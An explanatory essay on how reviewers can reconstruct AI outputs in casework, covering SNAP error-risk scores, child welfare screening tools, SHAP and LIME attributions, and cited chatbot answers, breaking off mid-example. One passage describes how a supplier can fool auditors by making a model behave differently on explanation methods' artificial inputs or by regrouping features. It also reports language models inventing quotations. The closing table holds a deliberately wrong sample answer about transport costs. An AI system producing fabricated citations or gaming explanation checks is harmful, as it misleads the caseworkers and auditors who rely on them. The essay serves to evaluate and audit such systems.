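# Traceable and opaque methods for explaining AI outputs in casework

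## What does a caseworker need to reconstruct about an AI output?

In casework, an organisation has to apply general rules to the case of one person or family. A benefits office works out whether a household qualifies for help and how much, an asylum unit decides whether someone needs protection, and a child protection agency judges whether a child is safe at home. A caseworker is anyone who prepares, advises on or decides such a case, whether in government, a court or a charity. Caseworkers increasingly use AI outputs, and someone has to be able to establish how a given output was produced and whether it is sound. That reviewer may be the caseworker, a supervisor, an auditor or an adviser acting for the person concerned.

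A traceable AI output comes with material that lets a reviewer check it step by step. If an output is opaque, the reviewer cannot follow how the inputs led to the result, even if it comes with an explanation.

### Where AI outputs enter a case

Casework produces long files. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied a large Canadian child welfare agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. The agency's workers usually draw up a service plan with the family in the first month, and they write notes of visits, calls, emails and observations throughout the case. The 720 families in the study had 52,748 notes, about 73 per family. A worker who takes over a family, or a supervisor who wonders why a case has stayed open for two years, has to find the few notes that matter.

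Rules are the other burden on caseworkers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme formerly called food stamps. These workers often have to cover a dozen or more programmes, while eligibility workers in government agencies specialise and make the decisions. The study calls only the nonprofit staff "caseworkers", but both groups are caseworkers in the broader sense, and both may have to answer for an AI output.

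Some AI outputs are scores. The software company SAS (2026) announced that it would give Nevada monthly risk scores for the SNAP determinations most likely to be wrong, so that staff can first review cases with a high chance of error and a large sum at stake. States want such tools for financial reasons. Suzanne Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that under a 2025 federal law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, and that the national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent. Michigan and West Virginia have also bought systems that flag possible problems. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested. SAS reports that Nevada's caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months, but that sum alone does not show how many of the flagged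 cases were correct.

Other systems answer policy questions, usually with a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Code for America (2026), a civic technology nonprofit, is building such a system for SNAP with the AI company Anthropic. The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes another, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises information about applicants' countries of origin. The Home Office also has a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which summarises interview transcripts.

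A draft calculation starts from documents. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* describes a toolkit from the company Nava that includes software that extracts required information from documents and software that fills in application forms for a caseworker to validate. A further step can use the extracted amounts to propose a monthly income, a deduction or a benefit.

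Agencies usually present these tools as assistance. Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, described the summary tool as an aid that decision-makers cannot use to decide a claim. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, makes the narrower point, which is hard to dispute, that both Home Office tools produce new text for the decision-maker, whereas an index would only lead back to the existing sources. A caseworker who reads the summary instead of the transcript therefore works from a model's selection. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a notice critical of the tools, the Home Office's own evaluation found nearly one in ten summaries so flawed that staff had to remove them.

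### Four questions about an output

A reviewer can ask which inputs the system received, which of them the output depended on, whether the same inputs would give the same result again, and whether the result is right under the rules. These are separate questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Inputs include the case data, any documents, the wording of the request and any passages the system retrieved. Suppose an interview summary leaves out an arrest that the applicant described. The transcript file may have ended before that page, or the model may have received the page and omitted the arrest. These problems have different remedies, and a reviewer can tell which one occurred from a copy of the exact text the model received.

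Reliance is harder to establish. An output relied on an input if changing that input would have changed the output, and a model may receive forty pages and produce an answer that depends on one line. In the Canadian study, Moon and colleagues gave a small language model, Llama 3.1, a case note and an activity from the family's service plan. They prompted the model to summarise the note first and then answer "Yes" or "No" as to whether the summary indicated progress on the activity. Because the full note was in the same prompt, a "Yes" could have depended on a detail missing from the summary, though a reviewer who saw both would naturally assume that the answer was based on the summary.

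Replay tests whether a result repeats by running the recorded system again on the recorded inputs. A fixed formula gives the same number every time, but a language model often chooses its words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Gosciak and colleagues give the example of a client who received a cash gift from a relative. Chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT models will generally answer that the gift counts as income, even with slight changes to the prompt and the temperature, but they can still wrongly answer that the client need not report it. Replay also can't show that an answer is correct, because a system can return the same mistake every time.

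To check whether a result is right, a reviewer needs the facts of the case and the rule, but may not need the system. SNAP's quality control works this way. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define an error in an active case as a reviewer's finding that the household is ineligible or its allotment is incorrect. A case can pass that test even if nobody knows how the AI produced any of the outputs in it.

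A caseworker cannot tell from a chatbot's average accuracy whether a particular answer is right. In the SNAP study, Nava's chatbot correctly answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions and 76 percent of a subset of 89 that the researchers asked in open-ended form. The caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). These conditions encourage overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output that the person could have rejected.

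In child welfare, even the human labels used to check a model depend on judgement. Moon and colleagues compared their model's labels with those of a researcher who read all 6,031 notes in 100 cases and consulted colleagues at the agency about doubtful ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.604 for the shortest cases and 0.402 for cases of roughly eight to thirteen months, so the model's labels were least dependable in longer cases, where a busy worker might most want them.

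### Reconstructing an output and justifying a decision

A caseworker reconstructs an AI output by establishing from records which inputs, sources, rules and steps led to it. This is different from justifying a decision, which means giving reasons that are true of the person's case and count under the governing legal rules.

Ordinary case records already cover both the steps a worker took and the reasons for the result. Connecticut's SNAP manual tells workers to explain in their notes "what you did and why you did it", including the source of the information, how it was verified and the method of calculation. The federal rule in the eCFR requires enough detail in the file for a reviewer to judge the "reasonableness and accuracy" of the determination. When a worker does the whole job by hand, an account of the steps usually also gives the reasons for the result. When one of the steps relies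 on an AI output, it may not.

Suppose a household's file receives a high error-risk score. The office has kept the model, the data and the score, and a reviewer who reruns the model gets the same result, so the output is fully reconstructed for an auditor's purposes. The caseworker then treats the household's rent receipt as insufficient because of the score. Under the same federal regulation, fitting the profile of an error-prone household does not amount to a lack of verification. The office therefore has no valid reason to hold that proof is missing, even though it can show exactly how the score arose.

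A decision can also be justified when no one can reconstruct how the AI produced its answer. For example, a caseworker asks a chatbot whether a deaf client who counts as disabled under SNAP rules may claim food for her hearing dog as a medical cost, and the chatbot answers yes. Nobody saves the exchange, and the supplier later replaces the model, so no one can find out what produced the answer. The decision to count the cost is still justified, because the caseworker has looked up the regulation, which lists the upkeep of a hearing dog, including its food, among allowable medical costs, and has put the receipts in the file.

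The justification alone may be enough for a single client's case, but reconstructing how the system produced a result is useful when that result turns out to be wrong. The reviewer then has to find the fault: a mistyped age, an outdated manual page, a misread document or the model itself. Where the fault lies determines whether it affects one household or every household the system has handled since the last update.

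### Four methods

Explanations of predictive scores apply to systems such as Nevada's. An end-to-end predictive model learns from past cases to turn case data into a score or class without a stated rule. Developers often add feature attribution, a method that divides the score among the input variables after the model has computed it. The caseworker then sees, for example, that a recent change of income accounts for much of a high score.

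Grounded retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, is used to answer policy questions. The system first finds passages in a set of documents, and a language model then answers from them and cites them. A reviewer can open a cited passage and check citation support, which is whether the passage supports the statement attached to it. A separate property, citation faithfulness, is whether the model relied on that passage when it produced the statement. Code for America promises that its SNAP tool will ground every response in verified policies. That promise is about the source of the material, so both properties still need to be checked.

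A rule-assisted model uses AI to read text or extract facts, such as the amount on a pharmacy receipt, and explicit, executable rules to compute or check the result. The reviewer can read the rule, see the values that went into it and redo the arithmetic by hand.

A case-level log records the inputs, system versions, retrieved material, outputs and human actions for each case. It does not explain an output by itself, but an office can combine it with any of the other methods. Months later, a reviewer can use the log to establish what the caseworker had on the screen, and can attempt a replay if the same version of the system still exists.

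### Degrees of traceability

"Traceable" and "opaque" are the ends of a scale, and the type of technology does not determine where an output falls on it. For example, a risk score might give two points for a change of job in the past six months, one for income from self-employment and one for a household of more than four, and a file that reaches three points goes to review. Statistical analysis of past cases may have produced those weights, but any caseworker can add up the points and see why a file went to review. The formula does not show whether the weights are sensible.

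A cited answer can be much harder to trace. The link may open a real passage that supports the statement, even though the model produced the statement from patterns it learned in training. The reviewer can then verify the claim but cannot see how the model arrived at it. Rule-assisted systems are often only partly traceable. A reviewer can inspect the sum, but cannot inspect the step in which a model read "$40" from a smudged receipt unless the receipt is in the file next to the extracted figure.

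How much a person can reconstruct also depends on their expertise and time. A programmer may be able to follow source code that a benefits adviser with twenty minutes before a hearing can't understand.

### The running case

In this invented case, a 62-year-old woman who lives alone applies for SNAP. She has medical costs of $90 a month, including $40 for transport to medical appointments, and pays all of it herself.

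SNAP subtracts certain expenses from a household's income before the agency calculates the benefit. Under section 273.9(d)(3) of the federal regulations in the eCFR, only the part of an elderly or disabled member's medical expenses above $35 a month counts, and special diets do not count. Allowable costs include the reasonable cost of transport and lodging to obtain medical treatment. "Elderly" means 60 or older, and Connecticut's manual, which applies the federal section, allows residents the deduction from the month they turn 60.

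Whether the client can deduct the transport depends on age here. Gosciak and colleagues used almost the same situation as a test question, in which a client claims transport to a medical appointment. The correct answer is that a senior may deduct it, but a client aged 22 to 59 who is not legally disabled may not.

The running case leaves out state standard medical deductions, which replace the federal calculation for some households. New Hampshire DHHS's *Medical Deduction (FSM)* lists a flat deduction of $135 a month for eligible households with unreimbursed medical costs above $35 and up to $135, though the amount may have changed since. The woman in the case lives in a state with no standard deduction, so only the federal rule applies to her medical costs.

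## What can a risk score and its explanation tell a reviewer?

An end-to-end predictive model starts with a table of old cases. Each row is a case, and each column holds one recorded fact about it, called a feature, except the last column, which gives the outcome. Software searches for the formula that best predicts the outcome from the features, and the agency applies that formula to new cases whose outcomes are not yet known.

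### From case record to score

In one large Colorado county, child protection teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how developers built a scoring tool for these meetings. They used about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014. Each record linked a child to a report and included several hundred features about the household. The outcome column showed whether the agency had removed the child from home within two years.

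The developers fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. They used a variant called lasso, which penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. The tool then sorts the probabilities into twenty bands and shows the team a score from 1 to 20.

The scale is uneven. A child with a score of 15 had a predicted 14 percent chance of removal, and a child with a score of 20 had a 48 percent chance. The screen showed both numbers, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score. The same score can also mean different things in different places. On a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado, a 20 meant a 35 percent chance, as Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

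Developers often summarise accuracy with the AUC, which was 0.76 for the tool that Grimon and Mills studied. This means that if someone picks at random one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the tool gives the removed child the higher risk score about 76 percent of the time. That is useful for ranking reports, but it still puts many pairs of children in the wrong order.

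If the office logged the feature values, a reviewer who has them and the weights can reproduce such a score exactly. An outside reviewer in this county would have had trouble doing so, because the designers and the county agreed not to publish the list of features that lasso kept, although the full list of candidate features is public.

Even a perfect reproduction would not show whether a report describes abuse or neglect under state law, which is what the team has to decide. The model estimates how often the agency removed children with similar records, and the current report is not one of its inputs. Grimon and Mills describe two examples from the workers' training. If a child with no history is the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation whatever the score. A child with a long history would probably score high, but the team should not investigate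 if the new allegation falls outside the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, accept that the score does not fully match the legal standard. They suggest it may still reflect that standard indirectly, because an agency removes a child only after looking more fully at the facts and the law. This is a fair argument for the score as a predictor, but it doesn't help a team that has to say what in today's report meets the legal definition, because removals from 2012 are not evidence of what today's caller saw.

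Screeners have noticed the mismatch. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a similar tool has been in use since 2016. All five participants asked about the mismatch agreed that the tool predicts a different kind of risk from the one they assess. One said that screeners think about whether a child will be harmed soon, not whether the agency will remove the child.

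### Dividing a score among its inputs

An agency can attach an explanation to each score, and the most common kind is feature attribution. Many tools divide the score among the model's inputs using Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to share a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee adapted the idea to predictive models in 2017, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and named their method SHAP.

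The Shapley method needs a baseline, which is a reference case or an average over many cases. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their values in the actual case and records how much the score changes at each switch. The size of a change can depend on which features have already been switched, so the method repeats this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score from switching that feature, taken over all those orders.

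Suppose the office that handles the running case has a model that predicts whether a SNAP determination will contain an error. The model has only two features, and the baseline is an applicant under 60 who claims no medical costs.

| Claims medical costs (A) | Aged 60 or over (B) | Predicted chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.20 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.78 |

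The 62-year-old client is in the last row. If A changes first, it adds 0.20 (from 0.20 to 0.40). If A changes after B, it adds 0.48 (from 0.30 to 0.78), so its average is 0.34. B adds 0.10 if it changes first and 0.38 if it changes second, an average of 0.24. The two averages sum to 0.58, the difference between the baseline of 0.20 and the client's score of 0.78.

Separately, the two features add 0.20 and 0.10, which would bring the score to 0.50. The remaining 0.28 is added only when an applicant is both over 60 and claiming medical costs. The Shapley method gives half of this amount to each feature, which is a reasonable convention. But a caseworker who sees two bars of 0.34 and 0.24 can't tell that nearly half of the increase comes from the combination.

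The split also depends on the baseline, even when the client, the model and the score of 0.78 stay the same. If the office compares her with applicants of 60 or over who claim no medical costs, the baseline is 0.30. She is in the same age group as they are, so the whole difference of 0.48 is attributed to her medical claim and none to her age. If the office instead compares her with younger applicants who do claim medical costs, the baseline is 0.40, and the whole difference of 0.38 is attributed to her age.

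Baselines cause confusion with real tools too. In a child welfare example from Zewe (2021), *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, three earlier abuse referrals can appear as a factor that lowers a child's risk, because the average child in the database has more. The arithmetic is correct, but a screener may conclude that the model is broken.

None of these numbers justifies a decision about the client's benefit. The SNAP regulation lets her deduct her medical costs because of her age, and that affects what she is owed. In the attribution, her age also raises the predicted chance of error by 0.24. This can be true, since caseworkers may well make more mistakes on files with a medical deduction, but it doesn't affect what she is owed.

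### What would change the score

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would change the output. If the office reviews every file that scores 0.50 or more, one explanation of the client's score could be that it would fall to 0.30 if she claimed no medical costs. Another, equally correct, is that it would fall to 0.40 if she were under 60.

These statements are easier to grasp than attributions, and a reviewer can test them by entering the changed values, but they are no better as reasons. The first sounds like advice to give up a $55 monthly deduction she is entitled to. The second describes something she cannot do, and if she could, she would lose the right to the deduction. A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the change would make an actual mistake less likely. It describes how the formula responds, and the formula may reflect a pattern unrelated to the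 cause of errors.

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of explanation screens built for child welfare screeners in a Colorado county, including a "sandbox" in which users could change up to four factors and see the new score. Screeners had asked for something like it because they wanted to know what could be changed about a child to reduce the risk. The model had learned correlations, so its scores could not show them that. The researchers found that what-if explanations made people more likely to read the model as a description of causes.

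The sandbox also let users get scores for records that no real child could have. The model stored a child's age both as a number and as a set of age bands, and a user could change one without changing the other. One participant wondered whether related factors would update automatically, but they would not.

### How explanations fail

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, an older alternative to SHAP, in 2016. To explain one score, LIME generates many slightly altered versions of the case, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the versions closest to the original more heavily. The user sees the formula's weights. Because LIME draws the altered versions at random, the explanation can vary between runs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two methods on synthetic data and finds that their results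 were similar overall but SHAP was more stable.

When both methods explain the same model, they often give different answers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites 2022 work by Krishna and colleagues, who called this "the disagreement problem" and found that practitioners had no reliable way to settle it. The 2026 paper holds the method fixed, varies the model, and finds that models that agree on their predictions can still receive different SHAP attributions. The developers of the Colorado tool also considered random forests and XGBoost, but chose lasso regression for its running time. If they had chosen another model type, a family might have received the same score with a different list of reasons.

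An explanation's accuracy is hard to measure because the true importance of each feature is usually unknown. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) avoids this problem by using a transparent model whose feature importances can be read off exactly. On a scale where 1 means the same order, a general-purpose version of SHAP's agreement with the true ranking rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME's agreement stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. The paper reports that LIME gets roughly half of the ten strongest features wrong, but the overlap it gives (0.45 on the Jaccard index) means about six out of ten are correct. These figures concern feature importance across a whole health survey, so they are only indirect evidence about the explanation of a single benefits case.

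A supplier who wants to hide something can exploit these weaknesses. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that the explanation methods generate. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a simpler manipulation, for situations where an auditor can run SHAP on a company's model but cannot control how the company prepares the data. The company can change how important a feature appears by regrouping its values, for instance by sorting ages into bands. The paper demonstrates this with race in US census income data. Such regrouping is also a routine part of data preparation, so an agency could distort its own explanations unintentionally.

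A reviewer also can't tell from attributions, even exact ones, how the model would treat a slightly different case, and better software can't remove this limit. In the running case, a second model could give 0.20 at the baseline, 0.54 for a medical claim alone, 0.44 for age alone and 0.78 for both. The Shapley values would again be 0.34 for the claim and 0.24 for age, so the client would see the same score and the same bars. But a client under 60 with the same claim scores 0.40 in the first model and is not sent for review, while in the second she scores 0.54 and is. To find out how the model would treat a different case, the reviewer has to run the model on it.

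### What screeners wanted to see

Despite these faults, screeners like attributions. Zytek and colleagues gave 13 child welfare screeners seven case descriptions each, with a score and the explanation screens. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and marked the list of factor contributions as helpful in 91.8 percent of them and the sandbox in 16.4 percent. Nobody chose the screen that ranked the factors by their overall importance to the model.

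The study used synthetic data with no real outcomes, so it could not measure whether the explanations improved decisions. Its evidence on trust is a little worrying. Screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own intuition. One of 12 data and social scientists who also tried the tool wrote that the score had served as a justification for screening a case out "without exploring in detail all the factors." Kawakami and colleagues note that several experiments have found explanations can increase overreliance, even on outputs with large errors.

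Six of the eight Allegheny screeners who saw a design listing both the factors the tool had used and relevant ones it had left out found it helpful. Screeners also wanted to see each factor's weight and the records behind it. One worker responded to the example factor "This is the mother's fourth referral" by asking what was in the reports. Four referrals could all concern the same incident or come from feuding neighbours reporting each other, and the score would rise either way. An attribution shows that the number of referrals affected the score, but the worker has to read the reports to learn whether it should have.

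All eight screeners who saw a design for adding and removing factors expected it to be useful, whereas the sandbox did poorly in Colorado. But the screeners had a different purpose. They wanted to remove people who had no bearing on the child's safety, such as deceased relatives whom the existing procedure required them to include. This is closer to correcting an input than to asking what would lower the score.

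### What caseworkers did with the scores

The most direct observation of scores in use comes from Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings covering 207 reports. The county randomly assigned some teams to see the score. Those teams discussed a report and reached a view before looking at the score and making the final decision. Each report took about 12 minutes on average.

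Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their view and never questioned those scores. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained it away, saying it gave too much weight to old history or to a single factor, or left out context. In one case they screened out a report with a score of 19. The researchers found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision, and no statistical association between scores and decisions.

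The teams had no list of how much each factor contributed to the score, so they came up with their own explanations, some of which were wrong. Several workers expected a high score where a parent had a criminal record, but the Douglas County model did not use parents' criminal records. A list would have corrected that mistake, but it would not have answered the workers' best objection, that the score left out the report they were discussing. The transcripts come from one county soon after the tool's introduction, and workers knew they were being filmed, so later practice may differ.

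Haim and Vaithianathan looked for effects on a larger scale, using about 130,000 client-referral observations from a large county in the western United States between 2020 and 2023. Each observation pairs a child with a report. For technical reasons, only the morning screening teams could see the score, so the afternoon teams served as a comparison. The paper reports modest effects that faded over time. Teams that could see the score screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the milder cases to a less intrusive assessment.

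The headline number makes the design look stronger than it is. The main regressions use 6,845 observations. The paper presents its method as a comparison of morning and afternoon teams before and after the tool arrived, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, and without earlier figures it is hard to know how much of that gap already existed. Vaithianathan also leads the group that develops such tools. The study is consistent with small effects but cannot establish them.

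The best evidence in favour of scores is the randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, which covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams could see the score for roughly half of the households, chosen at random. Children in those households had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. A combined index of six hospital measures also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not how they would combine them, so the second result deserves some caution.

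The teams did this without any explanation of individual scores, though they knew what kind of information went into them. They also didn't follow the scores mechanically. Investigations did not increase for high-scoring children, and the meeting notes suggest that workers who had the score spent more of their discussion on family structure and recent changes. With the family's history summed up in a number, they may have been freer to think about the new allegation.

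This seems inconsistent with the Douglas County transcripts, where the score changed almost nothing. The order of work may explain part of the difference. In the trial, the team read out the allegation, looked at the score and then deliberated. Douglas County workers had already formed a view when they saw the score, and had a decision to defend. The two studies also measured different things, and a score can shift attention across thousands of discussions without visibly reversing a decision in any one of them.

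### Models that a reviewer can recompute

Many of the problems with explanations disappear if the model is simple enough not to need one. Cynthia Rudin made this case in a 2019 paper, arguing that developers should "stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions" and instead use models that people can read directly, such as a short list of points or a regression with few terms.

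Caseworkers already use such models. Structured Decision-Making, the most common risk assessment system in US child protection according to Haim and Vaithianathan, adds and subtracts points for items a worker fills in. Its weakness, they argue, is that agencies in different states and counties use the same weights, usually without testing whether the weights predict anything locally.

A short regression can be just as open. The four scores in the running case follow from a formula with four numbers: start at −1.39, add 0.98 for a medical claim, add 0.54 for age 60 or over, and add another 1.13 if both apply. The client's total is 1.26. The reviewer can convert a total *t* into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−t), which gives 0.78 here and takes a minute with a calculator. The formula also shows the combined effect of age and medical costs as a separate term, which the Shapley values split up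 and hid. There is no baseline to argue about, and two reviewers will always get the same answer.

The Colorado tools are also regressions, but with 460 candidate features and undisclosed weights, they are no easier to recompute by hand than a more complex model. The features must also make sense to the reader. Zytek and colleagues found that even their regression confused screeners. One participant saw that missing birth dates for two parents lowered a child's risk score, and could not imagine why that would be protective. Reading the weight correctly did not help, because the weight probably reflected how records get filled in.

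Even the four-number formula gives no reason to doubt the client's file. It includes the 1.13 because other people's past files with that combination contained more errors.

### Where prediction may be enough

An agency that cannot examine every case has to choose which to examine first, and a prediction can be a legitimate reason for that choice. If a benefits office has time to double-check one file in ten, it makes sense to start with the files most likely to be wrong. The score then needs to rank files better than chance or habit does. The office can test this by also checking a random sample of low-scoring files, without needing an explanation of each score.

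The argument is weaker when the selection itself burdens people. A second look at a SNAP file may not burden the client if it causes no delay. A child protection investigation brings an official to the family's door, and Haim and Vaithianathan describe unnecessary ones as burdensome and often stigmatising. Yet they suggest that agencies could investigate every high-scoring report by default unless the team gives reasons not to. In Allegheny County, a supervisor who wants to screen out a report with a score of 18 or more already has to go through an override process. Under such rules, the score affects more than the order of work, because the burden of argument falls on whoever thinks the report fails the legal test.

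Haim and Vaithianathan support their suggestion with the finding that the score predicts removals better than screeners' decisions do. But the model was built to predict removals, and screeners are supposed to consider other things. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which were not in the model's data, and estimated that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have.

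In the running case, the score of 0.78 is a good enough reason to pull the client's file for review. The caseworker then has to check the client's date of birth and receipts. If they show that she is 62 and pays $90 a month for medical care and transport, the $55 deduction is correct. The model will still return 0.78, because it takes no input from the receipts.

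## How are cited answers produced, and do the sources support them?

A caseworker who has checked the client's receipts still has to know which costs count. The federal regulation defines those costs, but an office may also work from a state manual and years of policy memos. Nava's *Refining an AI chatbot that cites its sources* quotes a benefits worker who can keep callers on hold for only two minutes at a time. Nava designed its chatbot, which Gosciak and colleagues tested, for questions that come up during such calls.

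### From a manual to a cited answer

A grounded retrieval system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. It first splits them into passages, usually called chunks, because the model that later compares texts can process only a limited amount at once. The model Nava used processed only about the first 500 words of a text, so it would have left out three quarters of an unsplit 2,000-word document.

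An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers. Developers train these models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. When a caseworker asks a question, the system turns it into a list too and scores every chunk by how close its list is to the question's. A common score is cosine similarity. If each list is scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, the system can calculate this score by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products, which gives identical lists a score of 1.

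Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about the client's medical costs becomes (0.8, 0.6) and the passage with the general $35 rule becomes (0.6, 0.8). The score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The passage that allows transport becomes (0, 1) and scores 0.60. The system passes only a fixed number of the highest-scoring chunks to the language model. If that number is four and four other chunks score above 0.60, the model doesn't receive the passage on transport.

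In the last step, the language model receives the question and the selected chunks, with an instruction to answer from those chunks. According to Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, the company also instructs its model to say it doesn't know when the documents contain no answer. Nava's collection holds only official material that caseworkers are trained on, which keeps Texas rules out of answers about California.

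The size of the chunks affects both the answer and the citation. Nava first used fixed chunks of about 500 words, which gave the model plenty of context but produced quotations that started midway through one topic and ended in another. Single paragraphs were easier to read, but the model then chose worse passages and wrote worse answers. In the third version, the model receives whole sections, but the caseworker sees only the paragraphs that the model picks as most relevant. Nava judged this version the best of the three but published no accuracy figures.

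### Three ways to attach a citation

In the simplest design, the model writes its own citations. The system labels each retrieved passage and prompts the model to put the right label after each claim. The model generates these labels like any other text, so it can produce one that belongs to no passage. If it also writes its own quotations, it can attribute invented words to a real source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a court filing. The reference to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case, is accurate, but the quoted sentences do not appear in the opinion.

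In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often citation labels fail by putting 185 legal questions to six systems that used the same language model, document collection and instruction to cite. A retrieval system with an extra ranking step reached the right conclusion on 60.5 percent of the questions, but it did so with every citation traceable to a retrieved passage on only 43.2 percent. Missing and malformed labels counted as failures, so invented citations do not account for the whole gap.

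The researchers also ran every question five times. The same system gave an equivalent, correct and properly cited answer all five times on only 4.9 percent of questions, so a reviewer who reruns a question should expect a different answer. Prompting the model to follow a fixed legal structure led it to give traceable citations for nearly all of its correct answers. Stronger models also followed the prompt better.

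In a second design, used by Nava's chatbot, the model writes a summary and then lists the documents and paragraph numbers it used. Ordinary software fetches the stored text of those paragraphs and displays it with a link. In Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost*, Nava's product manager, Diana Griffin, says the citations "are not touched by the LLM". The model therefore can't alter a quotation or make up a document.

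The system can still choose the wrong paragraph to quote. Nava shows an exchange in which a worker asked about the Earned Income Tax Credit and got an answer about it, but the quotation below the answer was about the Child Tax Credit. Because the source text was on the screen, the worker could see the mismatch at once. It would have been much harder to notice with only a link to a long manual.

A third design finds the quotations first and writes the answer afterwards. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues describe one such tool, the Default Assistant, in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. A Stanford team built it with a California court. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded. Fewer than 9 percent of defendants in California debt cases respond, so court staff must find the defects in the plaintiff's papers themselves.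 They have a few minutes to check about a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The team audited 100 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Four had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 37 had errors the plaintiff should have corrected first.

The Default Assistant processes a file as follows:

1. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the PDF files, some of them scanned images, into text and keeps the layout of tables and headings.
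2. The system splits the text at page boundaries, so that a table stays with its heading, and stores an embedding of each page.
3. For each part of a requirement, such as whether a sworn declaration backs the alleged date of the last payment, a search that the developers wrote in advance retrieves the four or ten best-matching pages.
4. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotations and tables needed to judge that part.
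5. Ordinary software looks for each extract in the case file. It matches quotations approximately, ignoring differences in spacing, and finds tables by their values. If it locates an extract, it replaces the model's version with the file's own text. If it doesn't, it drops the extract.
6. The model receives the located extracts and writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites them.
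7. The system combines the parts, and a requirement fails if any part of it fails.

The reviewer can open each citation on the original page, where the tool highlights the quoted words if it can. Worledge and colleagues choose the evidence before writing the answer, an order they take from a 2024 paper by Slobodkin and colleagues, who called it "attribute first, then generate". They cite that paper's finding that this order leads to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and its citations together.

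If the model invents a quotation in step 4, the software will not find it, and the explanation cannot cite it. But the check only confirms that the quoted words are in the file. A sentence about a different account would pass, and the model could still misread a quotation in step 6.

The software may also discard real evidence if the model copied it inaccurately. That error is fairly safe in this tool, because a requirement without evidence should be marked "Not Satisfied", and a person then reviews it. It is more dangerous for the search to miss a page that contradicts the others. Suppose the search finds a declaration that gives a payment date within the limitation period but misses another that gives an earlier date. The quotation from the first declaration is genuine and seems sufficient.

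On its own, the assistant agreed with the researchers' labels in 86 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the requirement. These figures measure the accuracy of its recommendations, but a correct recommendation can still have a poor citation.

### Scoring the citations in an answer

Researchers usually measure citation support with citation recall and citation precision, two metrics that *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits to Liu and colleagues. Recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

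Suppose the office's chatbot gives the caseworker this answer about the client:

| Statement | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 62, she can deduct medical costs. | 2 (regulation, state manual) | 2 | Yes |
| Only the part above $35 a month counts. | 1 (regulation) | 1 | Yes |
| Special diets do not count. | 1 (regulation) | 1 | Yes |
| Transport does not count either, so after subtracting $35 from $50 she can deduct $15. | 1 (the $35 rule) | 0 | No |

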